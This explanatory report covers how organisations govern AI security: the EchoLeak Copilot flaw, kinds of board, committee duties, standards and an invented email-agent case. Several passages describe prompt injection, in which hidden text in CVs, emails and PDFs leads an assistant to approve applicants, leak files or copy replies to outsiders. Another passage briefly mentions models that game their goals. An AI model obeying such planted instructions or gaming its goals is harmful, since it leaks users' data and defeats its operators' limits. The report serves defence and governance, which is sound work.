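# Governing boards and institutional structures for AI security, and why they were only beginning to be established in the mid-2020s

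## What is AI security, and why would it need a governing body?

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and anything they can access against attack, theft, leakage and unauthorised action, including action by the AI itself. Most of the systems at issue are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text, code or actions in response to instructions. Organisations adopted them quickly. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that by mid-2024 more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an LLM assistant that reads a user's email and documents.

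An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products is a deployer, whether or not it built the model. Deployers were slower to decide who would be responsible for the security of the systems they used. A governing body for AI security is a standing group with a written remit to decide on, oversee or advise on AI security, and organisations were only beginning to set up such groups in the mid-2020s. The first reason to have one is that some weaknesses of LLMs have no known complete fix, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and where.

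### Security, safety and ethics

People often use "AI security" and "AI safety" interchangeably. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against deliberate attempts to steal secrets, tamper with the system or its data, or take the service down. In the paper's example from telecommunications, a checksum (a short number computed from the text) lets the recipient notice if noise on the line has garbled a message. A forger can compute a new checksum for the altered text, so protecting against forgery requires a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can behave well in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hijacking, and a medical system can keep out every intruder while giving biased advice.

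AI ethics concerns what a system ought to do and whom it might treat unfairly. Lin and colleagues place bias under safety. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the network equipment company, similarly defines safety partly as keeping a system's behaviour in line with human values and ethics. The distinction between ethics and security matters in practice because an ethics committee may check a recruitment tool for discrimination without considering whether an applicant could hijack it. Cisco's definition of security also includes accountability, which is not part of the traditional trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

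Safety and security are harder to separate once a model can act. An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as email, files or a browser. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public how to secure such agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists attacks through the data that a model learns from or reads, and backdoors planted in a model. It also lists models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by meeting the literal wording of a goal in a way their designers never wanted. Lin and colleagues' definition would put a model that games its goal under safety, because no adversary is involved. The distinction makes little difference to an organisation whose files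 an agent has deleted, which is a good reason to prefer the wider definition of AI security when deciding who should be in charge.

AI security is distinct from the use of AI in cyber defence and from defence against attackers who use AI, though it overlaps with both. In its draft Cyber AI Profile, NIST treats securing AI systems separately from the other two.

### How a deployment fails

The best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it should only read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV ordering the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This can happen because LLMs predict the next token (a word or piece of a word)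 from all the text so far, and nothing inside them firmly separates instructions from data. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, exploits a similar confusion, but programmers can prevent it by passing data to the database in a form that it will never execute. LLMs have no equivalent, and David C thinks they may never have one. Filters for suspicious phrases are a weak defence because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

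Confidential data can also leak without an attacker. In January 2026, Microsoft customers found confidential emails appearing in Copilot Chat's answers because the product had failed to apply the rules they had set to exclude such messages. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and in a 3 February advisory Microsoft attributed it to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

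Other failures start long before the deployer sees the product. Anyone who can alter the training data can plant bad behaviour in a model (data poisoning), and a model or software library from a public download site may carry a backdoor. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) divide an LLM system's lifecycle into 32 stages, separated wherever there is a change in who has access, to what, or how. They argue that tampering at the early stages carries through to every later one, and that controls at deployment seldom repair it. The paper synthesises earlier literature and does not measure how often such tampering happens. A deployer inherits all those early decisions from its suppliers and can check few of them.

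Thieves may want the model itself. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, contain much of what a frontier developer has paid for. Frontier developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models. An outsider can sometimes copy a model without breaking in, by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. Related attacks recover pieces of the training data, as Lin and colleagues note, so a hospital that has trained a model on patient records could have some of those records exposed.

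An agent with too much access makes all of this worse. David C suggests estimating the damage from an injected instruction by imagining that the attacker can directly use every tool the model has. The same article passes on a design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading a stranger's mail, for example, the model could do only what its owner would let that stranger do. CIO Dive reported in January 2026 that many companies had adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws or making plans to contain them.

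Shadow AI means staff using AI tools without their organisation's approval or knowledge. For example, an employee might paste a draft contract into a personal chatbot account to get a summary, which sends the text outside the firm on terms that nobody there has read. The firm's access rules and logs do not cover that account, and the people in charge have not accepted the risk because they do not know about it.

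### The EchoLeak case

In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve that email as source material, follow the instructions, and send confidential details from the employee's files to a server the attacker controlled. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft had installed several safeguards against this sort of attack, and the researchers got around all of them.

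Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data out of a production AI system. The word "weaponized" could mislead, because Aim's researchers showed that the theft would work, but Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

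A customer organisation's first chance to limit a possible leak came when it decided to switch Copilot on. Copilot can read whatever its user can read, so the size of the leak depended on choices the customer had already made about access to files. According to Microsoft, customers' administrators control who gets Copilot and in which applications, and Microsoft (2025) gave a dedicated "AI administrator" role control of the Copilot settings from that January. Administrators therefore had the technical means to limit the risk, but they may not have had the authority to accept it on the organisation's behalf, which no setting can give them. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so an executive who approved Copilot for a legal department in 2024 was in effect accepting the risk, perhaps without having heard of it.

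Aim privately reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and then closed the hole on its own servers. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who thought five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed part of the delay to the novelty of the problem, since it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Staying silent until a fix is ready is normal practice and keeps other attackers from copying the method, but it left customers with no say over the flaw and only the limits they had already set as a general precaution.

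When the news came out on 11 June, Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability and told customers they did not need to do anything. If the software had run on a company's own machines, its security team would have had to decide how fast to install the patch and whether to withdraw the program in the meantime. Here, customers only had to decide whether to limit what Copilot could use. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict it from using external communications in certain contexts. Such a restriction makes this kind of attack harder, but it also makes Copilot less useful, since the assistant may miss a relevant message from a client. A security officer can explain this trade-off, but the decision has to be made by someone who is also responsible for the business.

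A year later, in June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a similar problem called SearchLeak. The Next Web reported that this chain of three bugs could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after a single click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft again said, in its public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-42824*, that it had already dealt with the problem and that users didn't need to do anything.

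### Four kinds of governing body

The word "board" covers groups with very different powers. Charters and national laws vary, but the usual position is as follows.

| Body | What it can decide | Whom it answers to | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors and its committees | How much risk the company accepts, large budgets, and who the chief executive is. A board committee takes one subject, such as audit, risk or safety, and decides what the full board delegates to it | Shareholders, and the courts if directors neglect their duties. A committee answers to the full board | Run daily operations. Directors meet a few times a year and depend largely on what executives report |
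| Management committee | Whether a particular AI system goes live, with which data and access, and when to switch it off | The chief executive, who answers to the board | Overrule the chief executive, or give an independent verdict on its own members' work |
| Advisory board | Its own opinions and recommendations | Whoever appointed it | Compel anyone to act, or see what the organisation chooses to withhold |
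| Public authority | Whatever its legal mandate allows, from guidance up to inspections, fines and bans | Ministers, the legislature and the courts | Go beyond that mandate, or run a company's systems for it |

Public agencies have no shareholders and often no board of directors, so the agency head or a minister fills the board's role. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive in charge of an organisation's security. The CISO may sit on a management committee or report to a board, but is an individual who runs one department.

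EchoLeak illustrates how these bodies could divide the work. A board could have ruled in 2024 that no AI tool may combine outsiders' mail with client files. A management committee could have applied that rule in each department's settings, or kept Copilot out of the most sensitive departments. An advisory board could have warned both about prompt injection. None of them could have repaired the flaw, and only a public authority with powers over vendors could have tried to make Microsoft repair it faster.

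Many public authorities have no such powers. They can inform a company's decision, but the company still makes it. CAISI's request of January 2026, for example, invited comments until 9 March, and nobody had to reply. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters saw security worries as a barrier to the adoption of agents and wanted implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards from government.

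### Why ordinary security management does not settle the matter

A sceptic would be partly right to say that an LLM is one more piece of software, and that a competent CISO already has methods for software. The commenters in Riggs and colleagues' summary widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

Testing methods designed for conventional software fit LLMs badly. A conventional program usually gives the same result for the same input, but LLM output varies from run to run. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) notes that this variation hinders tracing, verification and compliance audits. Unfamiliar inputs are the bigger problem. An email worded as a routine business request got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Whoever approves an LLM system must therefore judge how it will respond to text that nobody has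 written yet.

The product also changes after approval. Batzolis and colleagues observe that updates to LLM systems spread automatically, often without manual review. A vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and customers may learn of it only from the results. Even when a vendor gives notice, the change can take effect before a committee that meets quarterly has its next meeting. On 8 December 2025 a switch for Anthropic's models appeared in the Microsoft 365 administration pages, and on 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. According to Microsoft, the switch was on by default for most commercial customers, but off in the UK, the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries. For models that OpenAI itself operates, Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*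 set a gap of fifteen days in July 2026 between the switch appearing and taking effect.

People outside the security department may decide to deploy AI. A sales director buys an assistant, a product team adds a chatbot to an app, or a supplier builds AI features into software that the firm already licenses. The security department may learn of the system only once it is in use, and may not control its settings. Changing Copilot's settings requires the AI Administrator role, according to Microsoft, and a customer can give that role to someone outside security. A CISO in this position can recommend safer settings, but often lacks the standing to tell a department that earns revenue to stop using a tool it likes.

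David C writes that a system may not be a good use for an LLM if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. According to the same article, SQL injection came to light in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the websites at risk were protected. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. LLMs could go through a similar period of attacks, with less hope of a clean technical fix.

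Some organisations can govern AI security without a new committee. An existing audit or risk committee can do it if its remit names AI security and the people who can switch systems off report to it. In a small firm, one director with the subject on the agenda may be enough. But the person or group must have authority over both the security department and the department that wants the tool, because each department sees only one side of the trade-off.

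## What would a governing body for AI security have to do?

A body with authority over both the security department and the department that wants the tool still needs a routine, or it will spend its meetings on the most recent proposal. The routine below has ten duties, roughly in the order they arise for an AI system. Most of them appear in standards or in what regulators ask for, but no single standard lists them all in sequence.

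| Duty | Input | Decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory | Purchase records, network logs, staff declarations, vendors' feature notices | Which systems count as AI, and who owns each | A register of models, agents, vendors, permissions and owners |
| Set the risk appetite | Business plans, known attacks, past losses | Which risks the organisation accepts and which it rules out | A dated statement with the board's approval |
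| Sort proposals by risk | A short form on data, access and power to act | Who decides: a standing rule, security staff or the committee | The form, the category and the reason |
| Approve, restrict or refuse | The proposal, test results, the risk appetite | Whether the system goes live, and within what limits | A decision with conditions and a named owner |
| Grant exceptions | A request to depart from a rule | Whether to allow it, for how long and with what precautions | An entry with an expiry date |
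| Commission adversarial testing | The system's design and a list of known attacks | What the testers attack, and which results block a launch | The attacks, the results and the repairs |
| Control suppliers and updates | Contracts, change notices, version numbers | Whether to accept, delay or limit a change | A version log with test results before and after |
| Assign the off switch | A list of the work that depends on the system | Who may switch it off without asking anyone | A rota of names and the result of the last drill |
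| Review incidents | Logs, and reports from staff and customers | What caused the incident, what to repair and when to restart | An incident report with an owner for each repair |
| Report upward | The nine other records | What the board must know or decide | The report and the board's minuted response |

### From inventory to approval

An inventory of AI systems comes first because nobody can restrict a system they don't know about. Purchase records list the AI assistant a department bought, but not the AI feature a vendor later added to the accounting software. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from NIST, warn that AI embedded in existing systems makes an inventory hard to keep current. For AI used in cyber defence, they recommend listing models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data,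 along with their integrations and permissions. Agents used for other purposes need the same detail. An entry that reads "chatbot, marketing" doesn't show which databases the chatbot can open, which someone responding to an incident would need to know.

A risk appetite is a written statement of how much of each kind of risk an organisation will accept. A board can use a statement that no agent may send confidential data outside the organisation without a person's approval to decide on a real proposal, but "We have a low appetite for AI risk" is too vague to rule anything out. Megas and colleagues want organisations to include AI-specific risks in these statements and revise them often, because attacks and defences keep changing.

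The statement does not have to be a separate document. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners in November 2026. The OCC (2026) writes that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for "super intelligence", the term US agencies have used for AI since an executive order that autumn. It reasons that AI adds to operational, compliance and credit risks that a bank already has to manage. So a bank could add a few sentences about AI to its existing statement and satisfy both documents.

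In guidance for examiners, the OCC suggests sorting proposals by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank hands over, and how closely people oversee the system, rather than by how advanced the model is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This principle is sound outside banking too. The guidance does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

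A workable form could have three questions: does the system read text from outsiders, can it reach confidential data, and can it send anything out without a person's approval? EchoLeak needed all three conditions. A proposal with at most one "yes" could go ahead under a standing rule with standard settings, one with two could go to security staff, and one with three could go to the committee. The form also needs a question about irreversible actions, such as deleting files or paying money, and a "yes" to that question should send the proposal to the committee regardless of the other answers.

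Approval usually comes with conditions, and each condition needs an owner who can be asked about it later. Exceptions need an expiry date because the person who granted one may leave, and nobody else will remember why it exists. The extra access should end automatically on that date unless someone renews it.

### Testing, suppliers and incidents

In adversarial testing, people attack a system as an enemy would. The governing body leaves the testing to others, but it should decide which results would block a launch before it sees any, because a department that has already announced a launch date will find reasons to excuse a bad result. Testers also need a list of attacks to try. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, with matching countermeasures, and it is taking comments until 18 December. Some of these attacks appear only when agents work together,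 so testing each agent on its own would miss them. Raza and colleagues describe one called prompt infection, in which a malicious instruction spreads from one agent to the next like a computer virus.

Control over suppliers starts with the contract. A customer can ask for notice before a model changes, the right to stay on the old version for a while, and help during an incident. A small customer of a very large vendor will probably get none of these and must rely on its own settings and tests. Some vendors provide an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data and software inside a product. Batzolis and colleagues point out that such a list can be forged, and that many models lack the cryptographic signature that would let a customer detect tampering.

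Shutting down an AI system requires someone with the authority to do it as well as the technical means. That person should be on duty whenever the system is running, be able to act without a director's permission, and know how the work will continue without the system. It also helps to put in writing that nobody will be punished for a false alarm. Closing the chat window may not be enough to stop an agent, because its credentials for other systems can stay valid until someone revokes them.

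Reviewing an incident requires a record of the exact text the model read, the version that was running and the tools it called. The vendor may hold much of this evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. A deployer is better off agreeing on access to logs before launch, when it can still choose another product.

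Reports to the board have to present AI risks alongside the organisation's other risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes how to combine the risk registers of technical departments into one risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that this means expressing technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. Directors can compare even a rough estimate of the expected cost of a leak with a possible loss on a currency contract, which they cannot do with a result like "14 successful injections in 200 attempts". The record should include the board's response, because a board that read the warning and did nothing has accepted the risk.

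### What the standards ask for

Four documents come up most often, and all are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organisation should keep an inventory of its AI systems, document roles and lines of communication, plan how to retire systems, and deal with risks from third parties. Executive leadership is responsible for decisions about AI risk. Govern does not specify a committee, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

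The Cyber AI Profile is closer to security work. It goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds AI considerations where there are any. Megas and colleagues ask that a human be responsible for an AI system's actions, and that organisations update AI policies more often than other policies and check a supplier's training and evaluation methods before signing a contract. They also recommend fitting AI into existing risk management and governance structures. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the profile gives references but no specific instructions for reaching the outcomes.

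Each outcome in the profile has a proposed priority from 1, the most urgent, to 3. For securing AI systems, updating policy gets a 1, while establishing roles and responsibilities gets a 3. The draft calls level 3 "foundational" but says this does not mean low priority. Megas and colleagues describe the ranking as subjective, based on expertise and observations in the field, so an organisation that has not yet decided who is in charge would be right to reverse the order. The profile was still a draft in late 2026. Comments on the December 2025 version closed on 30 January, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

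ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. Top management must set a policy, assign roles and review the system at planned intervals. The organisation must assess risks, audit itself, and state which of the standard's controls it applies and why it leaves others out. This standard comes closest to naming a governing body, because top management can be a group as well as one person, but an ordinary executive meeting can carry out the review. The organisation also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working process in those parts, but it is little evidence that the accepted risks were sensible.

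The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification and later a European standard, EN 304 223, which has thirteen principles across five phases of a system's life. The principles cover most of the technical duties in the table, including asset tracking, testing, supply chains and monitoring. Under one provision, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The code assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. A deployer will usually be a system operator, but the code does not prescribe which group inside the organisation should make the decisions.

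None of the four documents requires a committee for AI security. NIST's framework and the ISO standard name the leadership, and the Cyber AI Profile and the British code name responsibilities. This is reasonable, because the same text has to fit a bank and a firm of twelve people. But an organisation can follow all four and still have nobody who is clearly entitled to refuse a deployment. Some proposals for particular sectors go further. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) recommends that health systems set up an AI steering committee, or a centre of excellence, that includes top executives.

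Another gap is that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act don't show which stage of a model's life each requirement applies to, according to a comparison by Batzolis and colleagues. Most of the evidence that these documents call for is produced around deployment, so a deployer's committee learns little from it about the earlier choices it inherits from suppliers, such as which data to train on.

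### An invented example: the email agent

The company in this example, which sells and services boilers, is invented, as are its figures. The customer service director proposes an AI agent to read the 2,000 emails that arrive each day, look up orders, send answers and pay refunds of up to £200. The agent would read text from outsiders, access the records of 300,000 customers and send emails without human approval, so the proposal goes to the committee.

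Before the meeting, testers send a trial version 200 hostile emails. Fourteen of them get the agent to reveal something about another customer or to promise a refund that nobody is owed. The committee refuses the original plan and approves a narrower one:

- The agent may open only the records of the customer whose address the email came from. Its privileges then drop to the sender's, as David C's article advises.
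- Replies may go only to the address on file. Senders' addresses are easy to forge, and under this rule the answer to a forger's question goes to the real customer.
- The agent can propose a refund, but a person has to pay it.
- The duty manager on the service desk can switch the agent off at any hour. The director is its named owner.

The testers then repeat their 200 emails against the narrower version, and none succeeds. But when none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 200 emails that is 1.5%, so an attacker who sent 1,000 such emails might succeed up to 15 times. This estimate holds only if real attacks resemble the test emails, and attackers will look for ones that don't. The committee is therefore right to trust the limits on access more than the test score.

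The director also wants the agent to read attachments, because warranty claims arrive with photographs and PDFs. The testers have not tested attachments yet. The committee grants a 60-day exception, provided a person reads each reply that involves an attachment before it goes out.

A month later, the vendor announces a new model that will take effect in fifteen days, five days before the committee's next meeting. The committee's earlier approval requires a new round of tests whenever the model changes, and it allows the head of security to tighten the limits alone but not to loosen them. The testers have since added attachments to their collection, and the new model follows instructions hidden in four of the PDFs. The head of security ends the attachment exception that afternoon, lets the new model go live for plain text, and informs the committee.

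Two months after that, a customer forwards one of the company's replies and asks why a stranger was copied on it. The duty manager switches the agent off within minutes and revokes its key to the customer database, and the service desk goes back to answering by hand. The logs show that someone had forged emails from eleven customers, each with a hidden instruction for the agent to copy its reply to an outside address.

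The committee had required that replies go only to the address on file. The project team implemented this as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the model followed it until it received an email with contrary instructions. If the team had enforced the rule on the mail server, the server would have blocked replies to any other address, whatever the model wrote. Because the committee had put its requirement in writing, the reviewers could compare it with what the team had built. Otherwise, they might have blamed the new model and ended their investigation.

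The team moves the rule to the mail server, and the testers check it before the agent restarts. The committee searches the inventory for other agents whose limits exist only in their instructions, and finds three. The board receives half a page on the eleven customers, the cause and the cost. It includes a request to fund assurance, meaning checks by people who did not build or run the controls, because nobody had checked whether the system enforced the approved limits.

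### How much can one committee examine?

The boiler company's committee could give the agent this much attention only because it did not examine everything. Suppose an organisation receives 40 proposals a month and its committee can examine 8 of them properly. After a year, 384 proposals are waiting, and clearing that backlog at 8 a month would take four years. In practice, departments would go ahead without an answer, or the committee would start approving proposals it had not read.

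Sorting proposals first reduces the committee's workload. If standing rules settle 75% of the 40 proposals a month (30) and security staff settle another 15% (6), only 4 reach the committee. It then has room for four other items, such as exceptions, vendor updates and incidents. The committee can keep up as long as no more than 8 of the 40 proposals, or 20%, reach it. If the number of proposals doubles and the shares stay the same, 8 reach the committee every month and it has no time for anything else.

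All of this depends on sorting proposals correctly. Suppose one of the 30 proposals settled by rule each month should have gone to the committee. After a year, twelve risky systems are running that nobody has examined. The board would still think the committee was working well, because the minutes record 48 careful decisions and nobody complains about a proposal that went through too easily. The opposite error is easier to notice. If six harmless proposals a month go to the committee by mistake, it receives 10 for its 8 places, and after a year new proposals wait three months. People complain about delays, so someone will correct that mistake.

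The committee could use some of its spare time for spot checks. If it examines two of the 30 at random each month, it has about a 7% chance of finding that month's mistake, and about a 56% chance of finding at least one in a year. Automatic checks would probably work better. The person who fills in the form wants the tool and may understate what it can reach, but the inventory lists the permissions the system actually holds, and software can compare the form with the inventory every night. This comparison also catches a drafting assistant that was harmless when it passed under a standing rule but has since gained permission to send mail.

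### Do approval gates make matters worse?

Many managers object that approval slows useful work and drives staff to unapproved AI tools, known as shadow AI, and there is some evidence for this. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 31% reported unapproved tools in use. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company said that "blocking access doesn't work" and admitted to uploading company information to a personal AI app while knowing the security implications.

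The survey does not show that slow approval caused the shadow AI, because the published figures do not compare companies with strict and loose approval processes. Among respondents who asked for faster authorisation, 91% also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective. At companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, but there is no comparable figure for companies that moved slowly. Managers appear to want decisions that are both quicker and better, and holding more meetings is unlikely to achieve either.

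Delegated approval answers much of the complaint. In the arithmetic above, 36 of 40 proposals never reach a meeting, and those under a standing rule can get an answer the same day. Staff who can use an approved assistant right away also have less reason to use a private account. As at the boiler company, one person should be able to tighten limits alone but need the committee's approval to loosen them.

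Continuous monitoring can replace many of a governing body's periodic reviews. Joseph describes a routine that runs daily or weekly and compares a model's current accuracy and input data with a baseline. If the difference passes a threshold, the routine opens an incident, attaches the evidence and notifies the people responsible, including a clinical owner. If the breach concerns safety, it can also return to an earlier version or take the model out of live use. It logs every step for audit. Joseph reports no security incidents in two hospital pilots that used monitored systems, but one lasted about three months and the other eight weeks, too short to learn much about security.

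A routine like this is good for detecting gradual decline, but an attack may not look like that. The eleven bad replies in the boiler example would hardly have changed any average in a system that answers 2,000 emails a day. Security monitoring has to check individual actions, such as a reply to an address that is not on file. An alarm of that kind might have limited the damage to one customer, though it would have come too late to stop the first email.

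This suggests that a person or committee should have to approve a system before it first gets access to confidential data or the power to do something that nobody can undo. For most other changes, an organisation can let the work proceed and watch it closely, provided that someone is on duty to respond. That can be expensive, and a small firm with two AI systems and nobody to answer alarms at night may find it cheaper to review changes at a monthly meeting.

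## Who should sit on it, and how independent should it be?

The boiler company's committee set the right rule for its email agent but didn't notice that the project team had put the rule only in the agent's instructions. An engineer on the committee would probably have asked which server enforced it. Proposals for such committees include about ten kinds of member, each with knowledge the others lack.

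| Seat | What this member knows | A question about the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How attackers have broken into similar systems, and what the company can detect | What could an attacker do with every tool the agent has? |
| Engineering or data science | How the system works, and which limits are in code | Which server blocks a reply to the wrong address? |
| Legal | Contracts, liability and duties to report a breach | If the agent promises a refund, must we pay it? |
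| Privacy | Which personal data the company holds, and why | Why does the agent need a customer's full order history? |
| Risk | How this exposure adds to the company's others | What else stops working if this vendor has an outage? |
| Procurement | What the vendor has promised in writing, and the cost of leaving | How much notice do we get before the model changes? |
| Business owner | What the work is worth, and how staff really do it | Who answers 2,000 emails a day if we say no? |
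| Internal audit | Whether departments carried out earlier decisions | Who will check that the limits work, and when? |
| Outside expert | What has gone wrong at other organisations | Which known attacks have you not tried? |
| People affected | What a mistake costs the person on the receiving end | How does a customer reach a human when the agent is wrong? |

Not all ten members should vote. The business owner has to attend, because nobody else can say what the firm would lose if the board refused, but should not vote on their own proposal. Internal audit should attend without a vote, because an auditor who helps approve a system will later have to audit that approval. In a small firm one person may hold several seats, but nobody should hold both the business owner and security seats.

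Ten people are also hard to assemble. If each is free for 80% of meetings, independently of the others, all ten can attend only about 11% of the time. A committee that must react to a vendor's fifteen-day notice could require three members, such as security, engineering and legal, and call in the rest when a proposal concerns them. All three could attend about 51% of meetings, and if each had an equally busy deputy, the committee could fill all three seats at about 88%.

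Committees most often leave out the people affected. Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, recommend involving users early, through interviews and usability tests, and including ethicists and sociologists alongside technologists. This is harder for a security committee because it discusses unfixed weaknesses. A customer representative could help write policy and review incidents without seeing the test results. Staff are affected too. Joseph reports that when a hospital introduced a tool to predict how long patients would stay, some nurses feared that managers would blame them for patients who stayed longer than predicted.

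### A hospital's governance council

In Joseph's framework for hospitals, an AI governance council oversees projects and sits below the executive steering committee. Its members include clinical leaders and staff from data science and IT, legal and compliance, data governance, and security. Joseph leaves the list open-ended but names neither procurement nor internal audit. That is a weakness for a small hospital, which Joseph notes will probably depend on vendors for its AI.

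The council writes the hospital's AI policies and reviews each proposed system before anyone builds or installs it. It can demand regular reports on accuracy and near-misses, and it can suspend a tool until someone fixes a problem. For the length-of-stay tool, the plan also named clinical owners who could stop its use if it behaved abnormally.

Joseph's radiology case shows what each kind of member contributes. The council, reviewing a model that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans, asks for a test on 500 of the hospital's own scans. Radiologists on the council worry that colleagues will ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so the council limits the output to a few highly suspicious areas. The lawyers establish that the radiologist remains responsible for the final reading, and the cybersecurity team attacks the server before launch. A committee of security staff might well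 have attacked the server too, but missed the problem of false alarms. Joseph tells the case partly as a hypothetical, so it is better as an illustration of how a council could work than as evidence that one did.

The framework also has a scoring procedure, in which the council scores each proposal on strategic fit, data readiness, fit with existing work, risk, return on investment and sponsorship, then adds up the weighted scores. A high return can therefore make up for a high risk. With equal weights and a pass mark of 0.7, a proposal that scores 0.1 on risk (where 1 is safest) and 0.9 on everything else gets 0.77 and passes. The procedure also rejects any proposal that fails a gating criterion, whatever its total, so a hospital should make its security limits gating criteria. Otherwise the result depends heavily on the weights, which the executives on the steering committee set.

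### A new board committee or the audit committee?

Joseph's council is a management body. For boards of directors, the usual dispute is whether AI security needs its own committee or belongs with the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and often risk.

The audit committee already has much of the independence a new body would need. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed in the United States must generally appoint only independent directors to it and pay for the advisers it hires. It also reviews the company's other risks, so it can weigh AI against them. PwC's guidance *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) assigns the committee AI risks within the company's general risk process, the governance of models, and the use of AI in financial reporting. The full board usually keeps strategy, and other committees handle pay, workforce and directors' training.

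Supporters of a separate committee can reply that audit committees lack the time and the background. A survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US auditors, found that audit committees were overseeing AI more while their members were still preparing to do so (Cohn, 2026, *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*). In another survey, reported by Corporate Compliance Insights, 47% of executives complained of directors who sit on too many boards, and 35% complained of a slow response to emerging risks. A dedicated committee could have members chosen for their knowledge of the subject and could spend a whole meeting on what the company's AI agents can access.

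The same directors would usually staff a new committee, so it would add meetings without adding people, and directors who don't sit on it may stop paying attention to AI. Even technology committees, which cover security among other things, are uncommon at large companies. According to PwC's guidance, 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021, or roughly ten more boards in five years.

For most deployers, the audit or risk committee looks like the better choice, as long as it reserves time on its agenda for AI security. A separate board committee makes more sense if the company trains frontier models or if one failure of an AI system could ruin it.

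### Insiders or outsiders?

Insiders hear about problems first and can act on them. The boiler company's head of security ended the attachment exception on the afternoon of the bad test result, which no outside director could have done. In *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), a survey of directors, 53% said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings.

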